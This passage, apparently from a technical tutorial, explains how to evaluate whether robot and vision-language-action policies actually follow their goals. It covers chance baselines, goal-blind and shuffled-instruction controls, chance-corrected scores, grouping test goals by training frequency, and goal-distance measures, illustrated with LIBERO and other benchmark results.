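When the commands name every target equally often, each w_j is 1/k. The q_j add up to 1, so the success rate is 1/k whatever the agent's preferences are. When the commands are uneven, an agent that always goes for the most frequent target has a success rate equal to the largest w_j. For example, if the loading dock receives 70% of the commands and 30 other destinations receive 1% each, 1/k is about 3%, but an agent that always chooses the dock succeeds 70% of the time if it makes no driving errors.

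Even when each target is commanded equally often, 1/k is only the average chance success rate over targets. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows how far the success rate for a single instruction can be from that average. The researchers placed two objects one above the other and told three VLAs which to grasp, either by position or by colour, so the chance level was 50%.

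| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" (now on top) | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

Judging by its scores on individual instructions, Being-H0.5 often seems to have just grasped the upper object. Averaging those scores gives 65% on the position instructions and 70% on the colours, which looks like modest but real understanding. Its 95% on "red" is well above chance, but a policy that always grasped the upper object would score 100% on that instruction.

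GR00T-N1.6 scored far below chance on colours. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the policy still moved down after the researchers put the red object on top. An agent that ignored its instruction and always grasped one of the two objects would average 50%, so a score near zero means that the agent either grasped nothing or responded to the words in the wrong way. An evaluator who checks only whether a score is above chance would not distinguish these failures from ignoring the instruction.

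### Policies trained without the goal

The lighting, the layout or the robot's starting position may correlate with particular goals, so a list of targets can't capture everything a scene reveals about the task. The most thorough way to measure this is to train a second policy on the same demonstrations with the goal hidden, then give it the normal test. Its score shows how much of the test a skilled policy can pass from the scene alone.

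Lian and colleagues did this with a vision-language-action model on LIBERO. Fang and colleagues used less compute by taking three trained policies and removing the instruction only at test time. The table gives success rates from both papers for LIBERO's four standard suites.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' VLA, with instructions | 97.8% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 92.0% | 96.5% |
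| The same VLA, trained without them | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 86.0% | 71.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with instructions | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, removed at test | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0.5, with instructions | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| π0.5, removed at test | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |
| π0, with instructions | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 94.2% |
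| π0, removed at test | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |

On the Object suite, where the scene identifies the task, the policy that never saw an instruction scored slightly higher than its instructed counterpart. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that always completed the same task would score 10%. Three of the four goal-blind scores are within 0.2 percentage points of that.

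Removing instructions lowers OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate by 28 points, from 97.1% to 69.1%. The 69.1% average is not representative of any of the four suites. The success rate drops by 0.2 points on Object and 87.9 points on Goal.

High baselines also appear outside LIBERO. Lian and colleagues repeated the experiment on 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. The policy trained without language succeeded in 44.6% of episodes and the one given instructions in 47.8%. With 50 trials per task, or 1,200 episodes for each policy, a gap of 3.2 points could easily be chance. They also tested two other policies that received instructions, which scored 39.0% and 43.9%, below the policy trained without language. These policies generate actions in different ways, so the ranking may mostly reflect motor skill, and it is poor evidence of which policies follow instructions.

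A goal-blind policy has to be run, not just trained, because its action-prediction error can look fairly close to an instructed policy's even when its success rate is far lower. On a large collection of real robot recordings, Lian and colleagues' vision-only policy had an action-prediction error of 0.13, against 0.08 with language. In the simulated SimplerEnv tasks, which look different from the training scenes, the vision-only policy almost never succeeded, while the instructed policy succeeded in 55.2% of episodes.

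This control requires a second training run, and its result is only a lower limit. If a goal-blind policy passes 90% of a test, at least 90% of the test is passable without the goal, but if it passes only 10%, a better-trained policy might pass more. For example, the SimplerEnv result may be due to the policy handling unfamiliar images badly rather than to ambiguous scenes.

### Removing the goal only at test

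Removing the goal from a trained agent takes much less compute, but it both deprives the agent of the information in the instruction and gives it an input it may never have seen in training. A blank instruction can therefore disrupt the agent's movements even when the scene makes the task obvious.

On the Object suite, Lian and colleagues' policy reached 99.6% from the scenes alone. Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT also kept nearly all of its score, but π0.5 fell to 56.6% and π0 to 26.8%. The scenes were just as informative as before, so π0's low score must come mainly from the blank input. An evaluator who took 26.8% as the chance level would greatly underestimate how much of the test a goal-blind policy can pass. On the Goal suite, π0 scored below even the 10% that a policy can get by repeating one task.

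A low score without the goal can thus mean either that an agent depends on its instruction in a useful way or that it breaks when the text is missing. A high score is easier to interpret, because an agent that succeeds without its instruction doesn't need it on those tasks.

Training a separate goal-blind policy fixes this without changing the agent under test. Hiding the instruction at random during training, so that one network gets used to inputs with and without it, can damage that agent. When Fang and colleagues tried this with π0.5, the share of instructions it carried out fell from 24.4% to 3.7% for requests involving background objects in familiar scenes.

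### Shuffled goals

The last control keeps the agent, the scenes and the success tests but gives each episode a goal from another episode. The goals are still in the usual format, so a drop in success is more likely to come from the wrong information than from unfamiliar input.

For the delivery robot, shuffling the commands at random separates two agents with similar aggregate success rates. The collapsed robot still drives to the dock every time and scores 66.5%, as before. The clumsy robot, which follows every command but arrives only 65% of the time, now succeeds mainly when the original and shuffled commands both name the dock. Both name it in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of episodes, and the robot arrives in 65% of those, so its score falls from 65% to about 32%.

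The same example shows why a shuffled score can't be treated as a chance level and subtracted from the original score. When commands are shuffled, an agent that follows them does worse than one that ignores them. Shuffling therefore measures how much this particular agent depends on its goal, not how much of the test a goal-blind policy could pass.

In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran this control on π0.5 to check their benchmark, replacing each instruction with a random one from the same benchmark. Success fell substantially, and the policy succeeded only when it attempted the right task by chance.

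Success on the original task depends heavily on how the evaluator corrupts the instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared two methods on LIBERO. One replaced object names with random nouns, and the other replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. The table shows π0.5's success on the original task, with Fang and colleagues' blank-instruction result for comparison.

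| Instruction | Object suite | Goal suite |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Random nouns | 96.6% | 81.5% |
| Unrelated sentence | 64.9% | 11.7% |
| None | 56.6% | 10.2% |

Replacing the nouns in the instructions with random ones left the score on the Goal suite at 81.5%. The scene can't explain this score, because it is the same for all ten tasks, and guessing the task from it would succeed only about 10% of the time. The agent must still have been able to identify most of the tasks from the other words in the instruction, such as verbs and prepositions, so random nouns are not a goal-free control on this suite.

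On Object, using random nouns removed the target's name from the instruction but lowered the success rate by only 1.6 points. The further drop to 64.9% with an unrelated sentence is therefore probably due to the unusual text, as it is with a blank instruction.

A shuffled goal may also be impossible, for example if it names an object that isn't in the scene. A better version swaps only between goals that are feasible in the same scene and scores both the old goal and the new one. When Jiang and colleagues requested another visible, reachable object in the Object scenes, four policies completed the new task in 0% to 11.5% of episodes and the original task in 69.5% to 95.0%. The high scores on the original task show that the policies ignored the change, rather than trying and failing to reach the new object.

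### Correcting a score for chance

Once an evaluator has a baseline, it is natural to ask how much of a score lies above it. Let s be the agent's success rate and c the baseline. The usual correction is

corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

It equals 0 when the agent does no better than the baseline and 1 when it always succeeds. The formula comes from a simple model of the agent. Suppose it follows the goal and succeeds in a share x of episodes, and otherwise behaves like the goal-blind policy, which passes at rate c. Then

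s = x + (1 − x) × c

Solving for x gives the correction. The table applies it to OpenVLA-OFT, with its score without instructions as c.

| Suite | With instructions (s) | Without (c) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 83.2% | 86% |
| Object | 98.4% | 98.2% | 11% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 10.0% | 98% |
| Long | 94.5% | 85.0% | 63% |

Object and Goal have almost equal success rates, 0.984 and 0.979, but the calculation gives (0.984 − 0.982) / (1 − 0.982) = 0.002 / 0.018 = 0.11 for Object and (0.979 − 0.100) / (1 − 0.100) = 0.879 / 0.900 = 0.98 for Goal.

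The order of the steps also affects the result. Correcting each suite's score and then averaging the four gives 64%. Averaging s and c over the suites first and then applying the formula gives (0.971 − 0.691) / (1 − 0.691) = 91%. The second method weights each suite by 1 − c, so Goal alone receives 73% of the weight. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, so an evaluator who reports only one should state how it was calculated.

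The 11% for Object is unreliable because the formula divides one very small number by another when c is close to 1. In a suite of 500 episodes, the difference between 98.4% and 98.2% is one episode. If both scores came from 500 independent episodes, the standard error of the corrected score would be about 43 percentage points on Object, compared with less than 1 point on Goal.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the sample size. π0 scored 98.8% on Object. Its corrected score is 98% if c is its own blank-instruction score of 26.8%, but −200% if c is the 99.6% scored by Lian and colleagues' goal-blind policy. No formula can reliably measure instruction following on a suite that a goal-blind policy passes almost every time. It is better to print s and c side by side and leave such a suite out of claims about instruction following.

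The correction also depends on a model in which an agent always succeeds when it follows its goal. The clumsy delivery robot follows every command but succeeds only 65% of the time. With the collapsed robot's 66.5% success rate as the baseline, the clumsy robot's corrected score is (0.65 − 0.665) / (1 − 0.665), or about −4%. The collapsed robot scores 0, so the correction ranks it higher even though it follows no commands.

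### Tests with a low baseline

A better solution is to design the test so that a policy that ignores the goal scores badly. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this by putting several feasible tasks in every scene.

In MESA, each scene contains at least two object-destination pairs from training, so the pair the instruction refers to can't be inferred from the scene alone. The single-arm version has 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks. Each demonstration and test episode has its own layout and set of distractor objects, so a policy can't associate a familiar scene with one task.

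MESA also records whether a failed episode completed one of the other feasible tasks. If S is the share of episodes that completed the right task and D the share that completed a wrong one, the language following rate is

L = S / (S + D)

π0.5, the best of the single-arm policies, succeeded in 52.0% of episodes averaged over five suites. On familiar tasks it succeeded in 62.8%, with a language following rate of 87.6%. Rearranging the formula gives D ≈ 9%, so in the remaining 28% of episodes or so it completed no task at all. With object categories absent from training, it succeeded in only 26.4% and its language following rate was 44.1%. That implies that it completed a wrong task in about 33% of episodes, more often than the right one. The success rate alone would not have shown whether it was clumsy with new objects or picked the wrong ones.

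L, the language following rate, has a chance level of about 1/k on balanced commands for a goal-blind policy that is equally able to do k tasks in each scene. L excludes episodes in which the agent completed nothing, so for a policy that rarely completes anything, the rate is calculated from very few episodes. Wilcox and colleagues point out that the excluded episodes may involve misunderstood instructions, poor execution or both.

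*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the design principle a formal requirement. Each scene must have at least two plausible goals, and only one may match the instruction. In three of its four task families, the robot must pick up an object, and each of these families has a fixed number of candidates. "Reach" in the table means that the gripper came close to the requested object. Each figure comes from 100 episodes.

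| Task | Candidates | 1/k | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Motus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the named category | 6 | 17% | 34% | 82% | 76% | 41% |
| Find the named attribute, such as a colour | 3 | 33% | 44% | 81% | 76% | 69% |
| Find the object in the named position | 2 | 50% | 36% | 46% | 50% | 51% |

π0 scores 34% on categories, twice the chance level, and 36% on positions, well below the chance level for positions. Without the 1/k column, it would seem about equally good at both. None of the four policies clearly beats chance on positions, so these results give no evidence that they used the position.

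The right value of k is debatable for position tasks. Each scene contains two candidates of the same category and a third object as the reference point, such as the bowl in "the cup left of the bowl". A policy that chose at random among all three would score 33%, so a score near 50% could mean that the policy used the category in the instruction but not the position. The gripper might also pass close to both candidates in one episode, which would raise the chance level above 50%.

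Zhao and colleagues also varied the instruction for π0.5 in 100 fixed scenes with six objects each. When they named a different object in the scene, π0.5 reached the new target in 72% of episodes, against 74% for the original, as one would expect from a policy that follows its goal. When they removed the instruction, it still reached for an object every time and lifted one in 64% of scenes. A success test that accepted any lifted object would therefore have a baseline of 64%. If only the requested object counts and the commands name each of the six equally often, the same behaviour scores about 11%.

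## Grouping test goals by how often they were trained

Since default goals are usually frequent ones, a collapsed agent should do worst on goals it rarely trained on. An evaluator can check for this by grouping the test goals into strata by training frequency and measuring the success rate in each. This easily distinguishes the two delivery robots, because the collapsed one never reaches a distant point, while the clumsy one does equally well everywhere.

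Goals are harder to group by training frequency for robots that take written instructions. In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built LIBERO-Core from ten tasks in three of LIBERO's standard suites and prepared several sets of training demonstrations. The balanced set has 38 to 47 demonstrations per task. In the long-tailed set, a few tasks have most of the demonstrations, and the number per task ranges from 46 down to 5. For a reshuffled set, they randomized the task order and drew new long-tailed counts.

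| Task | Balanced | Long-tailed | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl beside the plate, onto the plate | 46 | 46 | 29 |
| Bowl beside the cookie box, onto the plate | 47 | 28 | 10 |
| Bowl on the cookie box, onto the plate | 45 | 19 | 8 |
| Ketchup into the basket | 42 | 15 | 42 |
| Alphabet soup into the basket | 47 | 11 | 21 |
| Plate pushed to the front of the stove | 39 | 9 | 15 |
| Bowl onto the cabinet | 47 | 8 | 5 |
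| Cream cheese into the bowl | 39 | 7 | 6 |
| Wine bottle onto the cabinet | 45 | 6 | 7 |
| Wine bottle onto the rack | 38 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 435 | 154 | 155 |

### What counts as the same goal

The simplest method is to count identical commands by matching text, but this undercounts any goal that has several wordings. In the robot experiments of *The Lie We Tell* (2026), each task has four wordings, and training picks one at random for each episode. If such a task had 40 episodes, each wording would have a count of about 10, and a new wording would have a count of zero. The undercount is worse for goals given as exact coordinates, which may never repeat.

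Counting commands with the same meaning together solves this but requires judgement. Two of the four wordings for one task are "Stack the cups" and "Put one cup on top of another". These mean the same thing when there are two cups on the table, but might not when there are five.

An evaluator can also count demonstrations by outcome instead of by command. The first three tasks in the table have different commands, but all of them end with the bowl on the plate. In the long-tailed set, the most frequent command accounts for 46 of 154 demonstrations, or 30%, while the most frequent outcome accounts for 93, or 60%. In the reshuffled set, the ketchup command is the most frequent, with 42 demonstrations, but the most frequent outcome is the bowl on the plate, with 47.

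Some evidence suggests that outcomes are the better guide to an agent's default. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six VLAs an empty instruction in the kitchen scene of LIBERO's Goal suite, where ten tasks are possible, and recorded which task each policy completed. π0.5, Fast-WAM and Evo-1 most often put the bowl on the plate. According to the available documentation, these policies had trained on all four LIBERO suites, and the Spatial suite also has tasks that end with a bowl on a plate. Two versions of GR00T N1.7, whose LIBERO training did not include the Spatial suite, most often did something else. This pattern was noticed afterwards and covers five policies, so it is only suggestive.

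Fang and colleagues point out that a task can be common in pretraining but rare in the scene where someone tests it. The reverse also happens in LIBERO-Core. The last five tasks in the table all take place in the kitchen scene, which has only 35 demonstrations in the long-tailed set. Pushing the plate is the most frequent task in that scene, but it is rare overall, with 9 of 154 demonstrations. An evaluator should therefore count each task's demonstrations both overall and in the test scene.

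### Demonstrations, updates and relabelled goals

The natural unit for counting how often a goal was trained is the episode for an agent that learns from reward, and the demonstration for one that imitates recordings. Neither count measures exactly how many gradient updates (adjustments to the network's weights) a goal contributed to. If training draws individual time steps at random, a demonstration that lasts twice as long contributes about twice as much.

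Resampling separates the two further. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a fine-tuning stage that balances sampling across tasks, so a task's share of the updates no longer follows its share of the demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues tested partial balancing on the long-tailed set. The probability of drawing a demonstration from task j was

p_j = n_j^q / Σ_i n_i^q

where n_j is the number of demonstrations of task j. With q = 1, training follows the original counts, and with q = 0, it would draw every task equally often. The shares in the next table are calculated from this formula, and the success rates are the published averages over all ten tasks.

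| q | Share of draws, most frequent task | Share of draws, rarest task | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no resampling) | 29.9% | 3.2% | 26.5% |
| 0.75 | 23.9% | 4.5% | 25.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.4% | 6.1% | 25.1% |
| 0.25 | 13.8% | 7.9% | 27.1% |

At q = 0.25, the rarest task received more than twice its original share, but average success barely changed. With 900 episodes per average, differences this small could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that resampling repeats the same few demonstrations without adding variety. If so, the number of different demonstrations matters more here than the number of updates. But they report only the average for this experiment, which could hide a gain on rare tasks offset by a loss on frequent ones.

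Extra demonstrations don't always add variety either. Chen and colleagues trained policies on between 25% and 100% of the original LIBERO data, keeping the number of training steps fixed. At every size, success with swapped objects or a new target stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks. Their explanation is that demonstrations of one command tend to show nearly the same movement, so adding more doesn't show the policy when it should move differently. It therefore helps to report how many different layouts the demonstrations in each count cover.

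Hindsight relabelling complicates the count in another way. The delivery robot drives along the same corridor on every trip to the dock, so points in that corridor can become frequent training goals too. A far corner that operators set as the goal in 1% of episodes gains no relabelled examples if the robot never reached it. An evaluator needs one count of commanded goals and another of the goals the learner trained on. The second count has to come from a log kept during training, because many learners choose new relabelled goals at each update.

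### Counts for held-out goals

A held-out goal has a training count of zero by definition. Putting all such goals in one group would mix a point 40 cm from the dock with one in the far corner, so each needs a count based on those of nearby training goals.

One option is the count of the nearest trained goal. Chen and colleagues write the nearest trained instruction to a new instruction ℓ as

k(ℓ) = argmin_j d(f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j))

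Here ℓ_j is the j-th trained instruction, f turns an instruction into a list of numbers, and d is the distance between two such lists. The formula comes from an idealized model of a policy that looks up a familiar movement for each instruction. After choosing a suitable distance, an evaluator can use the formula to assign ℓ the training count of instruction k(ℓ).

The other option is to add up the counts of all trained goals within some radius. Suppose 700 of the delivery robot's 1,000 training commands named the dock and 2 named an office door 3 m from the dock. A test point 1 m from the door and 3 m from the dock has a count of 2 by the nearest-goal rule. With a 4 m radius, its count is 702 if there are no other trained goals nearby. The nearest-goal count suits an agent that switches to the closest trained goal, while the radius count suits one that may switch to a very frequent goal even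 when another trained goal is closer. If the two rules put a test goal in different groups, the evaluator should report the results both ways.

### Choosing the groups in advance

The boundary between "rare" and "frequent" tasks can determine which training method looks better. In *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the long-tailed LIBERO-Core experiment with ordinary training and with Zhu and colleagues' method, which adds artificial demonstrations of the arm approaching the objects from rare tasks.

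The paper's appendix defines the rare group as seven tasks, but its main text uses only the three rarest. The added demonstrations raise average success from 32.5% to 34.6% across the seven tasks but lower it from 16.2% to 11.3% across the three. Most of the reversal comes from one task, putting the wine bottle on the cabinet, where success falls from 38.1% to 20.9%. An evaluator should write down the boundary of the rare group before running the test, because someone who chose it after seeing these numbers could support either conclusion.

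There are three common ways to set up the comparison:

- **Quantiles** divide the goals by rank, for example into thirds. Equal groups give success rates of roughly equal precision, but a boundary can fall between similar counts. Zhu and colleagues call the top 30% of tasks frequent, which separates a task with 19 demonstrations from one with 15.
- **Fixed cut-offs**, such as "fewer than 10 demonstrations", stay the same when someone adds a test goal and are easy to compare between studies of similar size. They travel badly to larger datasets, where 46 demonstrations might be few, and they can leave a group almost empty.
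- **A continuous curve** plots each goal's success against its count, usually on a logarithmic scale. It needs no boundaries and can show whether success declines gradually or drops suddenly. But each goal is only one point on the curve, however many episodes it receives, so ten goals are too few to fix its shape.

For a test as small as LIBERO-Core, it is best to report every task's training count and success rate as well as the group averages, so that readers can move the boundary between groups themselves.

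### Results on LIBERO-Core

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, once on the balanced set and once on the long-tailed set. They tested each task in 90 episodes, 30 for each of three random seeds. For the seven rare tasks, they also recorded how often the arm failed before it got close to the target object.

| Task | Long-tailed count | Success, balanced | Success, long-tailed | Missed object, balanced | Missed object, long-tailed |
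|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl beside plate | 46 | 78.9% | 56.7% | – | – |
| Bowl beside cookie box | 28 | 78.9% | 60.0% | – | – |
| Bowl on cookie box | 19 | 63.3% | 45.6% | – | – |
| Ketchup | 15 | 67.8% | 56.7% | 7.8% | 11.1% |
| Alphabet soup | 11 | 68.9% | 14.4% | 2.2% | 32.2% |
| Push plate | 9 | 28.9% | 25.6% | 4.4% | 18.9% |
| Bowl onto cabinet | 8 | 52.2% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 93.3% |
| Cream cheese | 7 | 41.1% | 2.2% | 16.7% | 43.3% |
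| Bottle onto cabinet | 6 | 30.0% | 4.4% | 42.2% | 71.1% |
| Bottle onto rack | 5 | 11.1% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 41.1% |

The averages below are calculations from this table.

| Average | Balanced training | Long-tailed training |
|---|---|---|
| Three frequent tasks | 73.7% | 54.1% |
| Seven rare tasks | 42.9% | 14.8% |
| All ten, weighted equally | 52.1% | 26.6% |
| All ten, weighted by long-tailed count | 65.0% | 41.8% |

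The right weights depend on the evaluator's question. The long-tailed policy succeeds on more than half of its attempts at frequent tasks but about one in seven at rare ones, and neither overall average shows this difference.

Success rates also vary within the rare group. The policy does as well on the ketchup task, which has 15 demonstrations, as on the task with 46. Moving ketchup into the frequent group would raise that group's average only from 54.1% to 54.8%, but would lower the average for the remaining six rare tasks to 7.8%.

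### Rare tasks may also be harder

When some tasks were made rare in the training data, the gap between frequent and rare tasks was 39 points. The policy trained on balanced data already had a gap of 31 points between the same two groups. Most of the gap was therefore present without any imbalance in training, so the 39-point figure alone is not strong evidence that training frequency matters.

A curve would have had the same problem. Across the ten tasks, the rank correlation between the number of demonstrations in the long-tailed data and the long-tailed policy's success is 0.88, where 1 means the two rank the tasks identically. The correlation between those same counts and the balanced policy's success is also 0.88, even though the balanced policy had nearly equal numbers of demonstrations for each task. This is probably because Zhu and colleagues ordered the tasks by how common their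 skills are in a large collection of robot recordings, and common skills are often easier.

Compared with balanced training, long-tailed training lowered success on the frequent tasks from 73.7% to 54.1%, a relative fall of about 27%, and on the rare tasks from 42.9% to 14.8%, a relative fall of about 66%. In percentage points, the falls were about 20 and 28. Both measures suggest that losing demonstrations hurt the rare tasks more, but the difference is much larger in relative terms.

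This control has a weakness, because the balanced set is also almost three times as large as the long-tailed one. The first task had 46 demonstrations in both sets, yet its success fell from 78.9% to 56.7% with long-tailed training, so something other than its own count must have lowered it, perhaps the smaller dataset or a shorter training run. In the repeat by Chen, Xu and colleagues, balanced training took 100,738 updates and long-tailed training took 34,622. A better control would use a balanced set the same size as the long-tailed one, with about 15 demonstrations per task, and train for the same number of updates.

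The repeat experiment found the same overall pattern but a smaller effect. Success fell by about 13% on the frequent tasks and 37% on the rare ones. Results for individual tasks differed much more between the two experiments, so it is risky to draw conclusions about a single task from one experiment. In the repeat, success on the first task rose from 56.6% to 68.4% under long-tailed training, and the long-tailed policy put the wine bottle on the cabinet in 38.1% of episodes, compared with 4.4% in the original experiment.

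### Where the rare tasks fail

On rare tasks, the arm missed the object more often after long-tailed training, in an average of 44% of episodes compared with 13% after balanced training. It reached the object but failed later about as often, in 41% of episodes compared with 44%.

Zhu and colleagues express this as a relative risk, the probability of failure after long-tailed training divided by the probability after balanced training. The geometric mean over the rare tasks was 4.0 for failing to reach the object and 1.6 for failing afterwards, among episodes that reached it. They conclude that too little data weakens the policy's spatial reasoning, so it can no longer determine precisely where to move.

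This explanation is plausible, but the measurement can't distinguish it from default-goal collapse. Zhu and colleagues recorded whether the arm reached the right object, not where it went instead. A policy that aims badly at the wine bottle and misses is therefore recorded the same way as one that goes straight to the bowl.

In the task of putting the bowl on the cabinet, the arm missed the bowl in 84 of 90 episodes, even though all three frequent tasks involve picking up a bowl. A policy that was simply drawn to the most familiar object should have at least reached it. The misses are consistent with poor spatial reasoning, but also with a policy that reaches for places where the bowl stood in the frequent tasks, a behavior that other researchers have found in the π family.

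In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), policies kept making coherent grasping movements but increasingly failed to select the requested object as its position became less predictable. The paper concludes that the main limit was target selection, rather than scarce data or unstable control. Low success on rare goals is therefore a reason to check for collapse, but is not enough to establish it.

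### What the policy does instead

Chen, Xu and colleagues tested more directly whether frequency draws a policy toward the wrong goal. They placed two objects on either side of a container and gave one of them up to 20 times as many demonstrations as the other. They then requested the rare object and looked at the policy's predicted sideways movement. Their score is

P(frequent) / (P(frequent) + P(rare))

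where P(frequent) is the probability that the policy gives to moving toward the frequent object and P(rare) is the probability of moving toward the rare one. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

As the imbalance grew, the score rose and the arm first moved toward the frequent object in a larger share of episodes. When the researchers swapped which object was frequent, the preference reversed, so it was not just a habit of moving left or right. Hiding the relevant parts of the image pushed the predictions further toward the frequent object.

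This is good evidence that training frequency can shape a default, but it has two limits. The researchers made the rare object rarer by removing its demonstrations, so imbalance and scarcity increased together. They also measured first movements rather than completed tasks. For the ten LIBERO-Core tasks, they report success rates but not which other task the policy carried out.

That record would be especially useful in the kitchen scene. In the original experiment, success on pushing the plate, the most frequent task there, hardly fell, while the other four tasks dropped to between 0% and 4.4%. This could mean that the policy had made plate-pushing its default in that scene, or that pushing was easier to learn than grasping. A plate default can't explain every failure, because in 54% of the cream cheese episodes the arm reached the cheese before failing.

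A policy can have a default even when it was trained equally often on every task. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GR00T N1.7 on exactly 20 demonstrations of each of the ten kitchen tasks. Given an empty instruction, the policy completed some task in 126 of 200 episodes. It put the wine bottle on the rack in 52 of these and turned on the stove in 45, so these two tasks made up 77% of the completions. But when given the command for a different trained task in the same scene, it completed that task in 92% of episodes. A default that appears without an instruction may therefore disappear when the policy receives a familiar one.

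Agents can also choose the wrong goal for reasons unrelated to training frequency. Wilcox and colleagues recorded which object π0.5 chose when it completed the wrong task on their MESA benchmark. A few mistakes recurred often, and many were visually plausible, such as taking a peach or a tomato for an apple. Evaluators who record the chosen object as well as the failure can check whether that object appeared more often in training than the requested one or only looked similar.

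### The order of training

Training frequency also doesn't capture when the agent trained on a goal. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, each training stage lasted 3 million steps, so agents with two stages trained equally long on each goal. If frequency alone determined their preferences, the order of the stages would not matter.

The order of training mattered when the two goals shared a colour or shape. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more strongly, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Looking for red, which it had learned in the first stage, also worked in the second, so it had little need to learn about the shape. When the two goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

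They then measured how much the order of the stages helps to predict behaviour. Their best model simulated the stages in sequence. In 87.7% of clear cases, it correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous was right in 87.1% of those cases, and one that considered only the last stage was right in 77.3%. Including the training goals from both stages therefore improved prediction much more than modelling their order did. These agents had no goal input, so the size of the effect may differ in an agent that receives commands.

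For a vision-language-action model, this means counting each stage of training separately. MiniVLA was trained on another LIBERO collection, LIBERO-90, before Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it, and the LIBERO-Core counts exclude the LIBERO-90 demonstrations. The GR00T policy with 20 demonstrations per task also started from a version trained on LIBERO's Long suite, which may have contributed to its preference for the wine rack and the stove.

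Sometimes there are no counts of how often each goal was trained. SmolVLA's published documentation doesn't state which data its LIBERO version was trained on. When Jang and colleagues gave the model an empty instruction, the gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes, but without the training records we can't check whether the stove was a frequent target in training.

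## Measuring how close a test goal lies to trained goals

If the delivery robot trained on the point (12.00, 5.00), then (12.01, 5.00) is a held-out goal. So is a corner the robot never visited, and so is "fold the towel" for a robot arm that has only moved bowls. Researchers may call all three goals "unseen", even though the first is almost identical to a trained goal and the last is a new kind of task.

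In *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026) object to the word "unseen" because it covers different degrees of novelty. A new countertop colour and a new kitchen layout both make a task unseen, but the new layout demands far more of the robot. Some evaluators separate these degrees. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) divides π0.5's unseen tasks into those that resemble trained tasks and those with no similar objects or motions. This is better than a single group, but someone still has to judge what counts as similar. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* that different papers test different kinds of generalization in settings that are hard to reproduce.

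An evaluator can measure how close a test goal is to a trained goal by comparing their outcomes, counting the steps between those outcomes, comparing the wording of the commands, or comparing the actions the goals require, but each method misleads in some cases.

### Distance between outcomes

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the success test as d(f(s), g) ≤ ε, where f picks out the part of the state that the goal describes, d is a distance and ε is the tolerance. An evaluator can use the same distance to compare a test goal with the trained goals g_j:

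outcome distance = min_j d(g, g_j) / ε

The delivery robot has a tolerance of 1 m, so a point 40 cm from the dock has an outcome distance of 0.4. When the outcome distance is below 1, a robot that stops exactly at the trained goal also passes the test goal. Between 1 and 2, some stopping points satisfy both goals, and above 2 none do.

Dividing the gap by the tolerance makes gaps comparable across environments. A gap of 60 cm is 12 tolerances for a robot arm with a 5 cm tolerance, but 0.3 tolerances for a maze with a 2 m tolerance.

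An average over unseen goals can combine goals at different distances from the trained ones. In *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026), policies that push a T-shaped block to a goal angle were trained on −45° and +45° and tested on seven other angles. Four of those are 15° from the nearest trained angle, two are 30° away and one is 45° away. The best method succeeded in 34.9% of episodes across all seven, but this average doesn't show how success varied with distance.

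Outcome distance is misleading when an obstacle separates the test goal from the trained goal. If a test point lies 1.5 m from the dock but on the other side of a wall, and the only way round is 24 m long, its outcome distance is still only 1.5 m.

### Steps from one outcome to the other

Measuring distance in steps accounts for the wall. If the delivery robot covers 0.5 m per step, the point behind the wall is 48 steps from the dock, while the point 40 cm away is one step.

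Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, define this temporal distance as

d*(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g)

V*(s, g) is the best achievable return from state s when the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching g and each step of delay multiplies that reward by γ. If the shortest route takes d steps and nothing is random, V* = γ^d, so d = log_γ V*. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.74 corresponds to about 30 steps.

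The number of steps between two outcomes can depend on the direction. A robot arm can knock a cup off a table in a few steps but may be unable to put it back. An evaluator should therefore state whether the count runs from the trained outcome to the test outcome or the other way.

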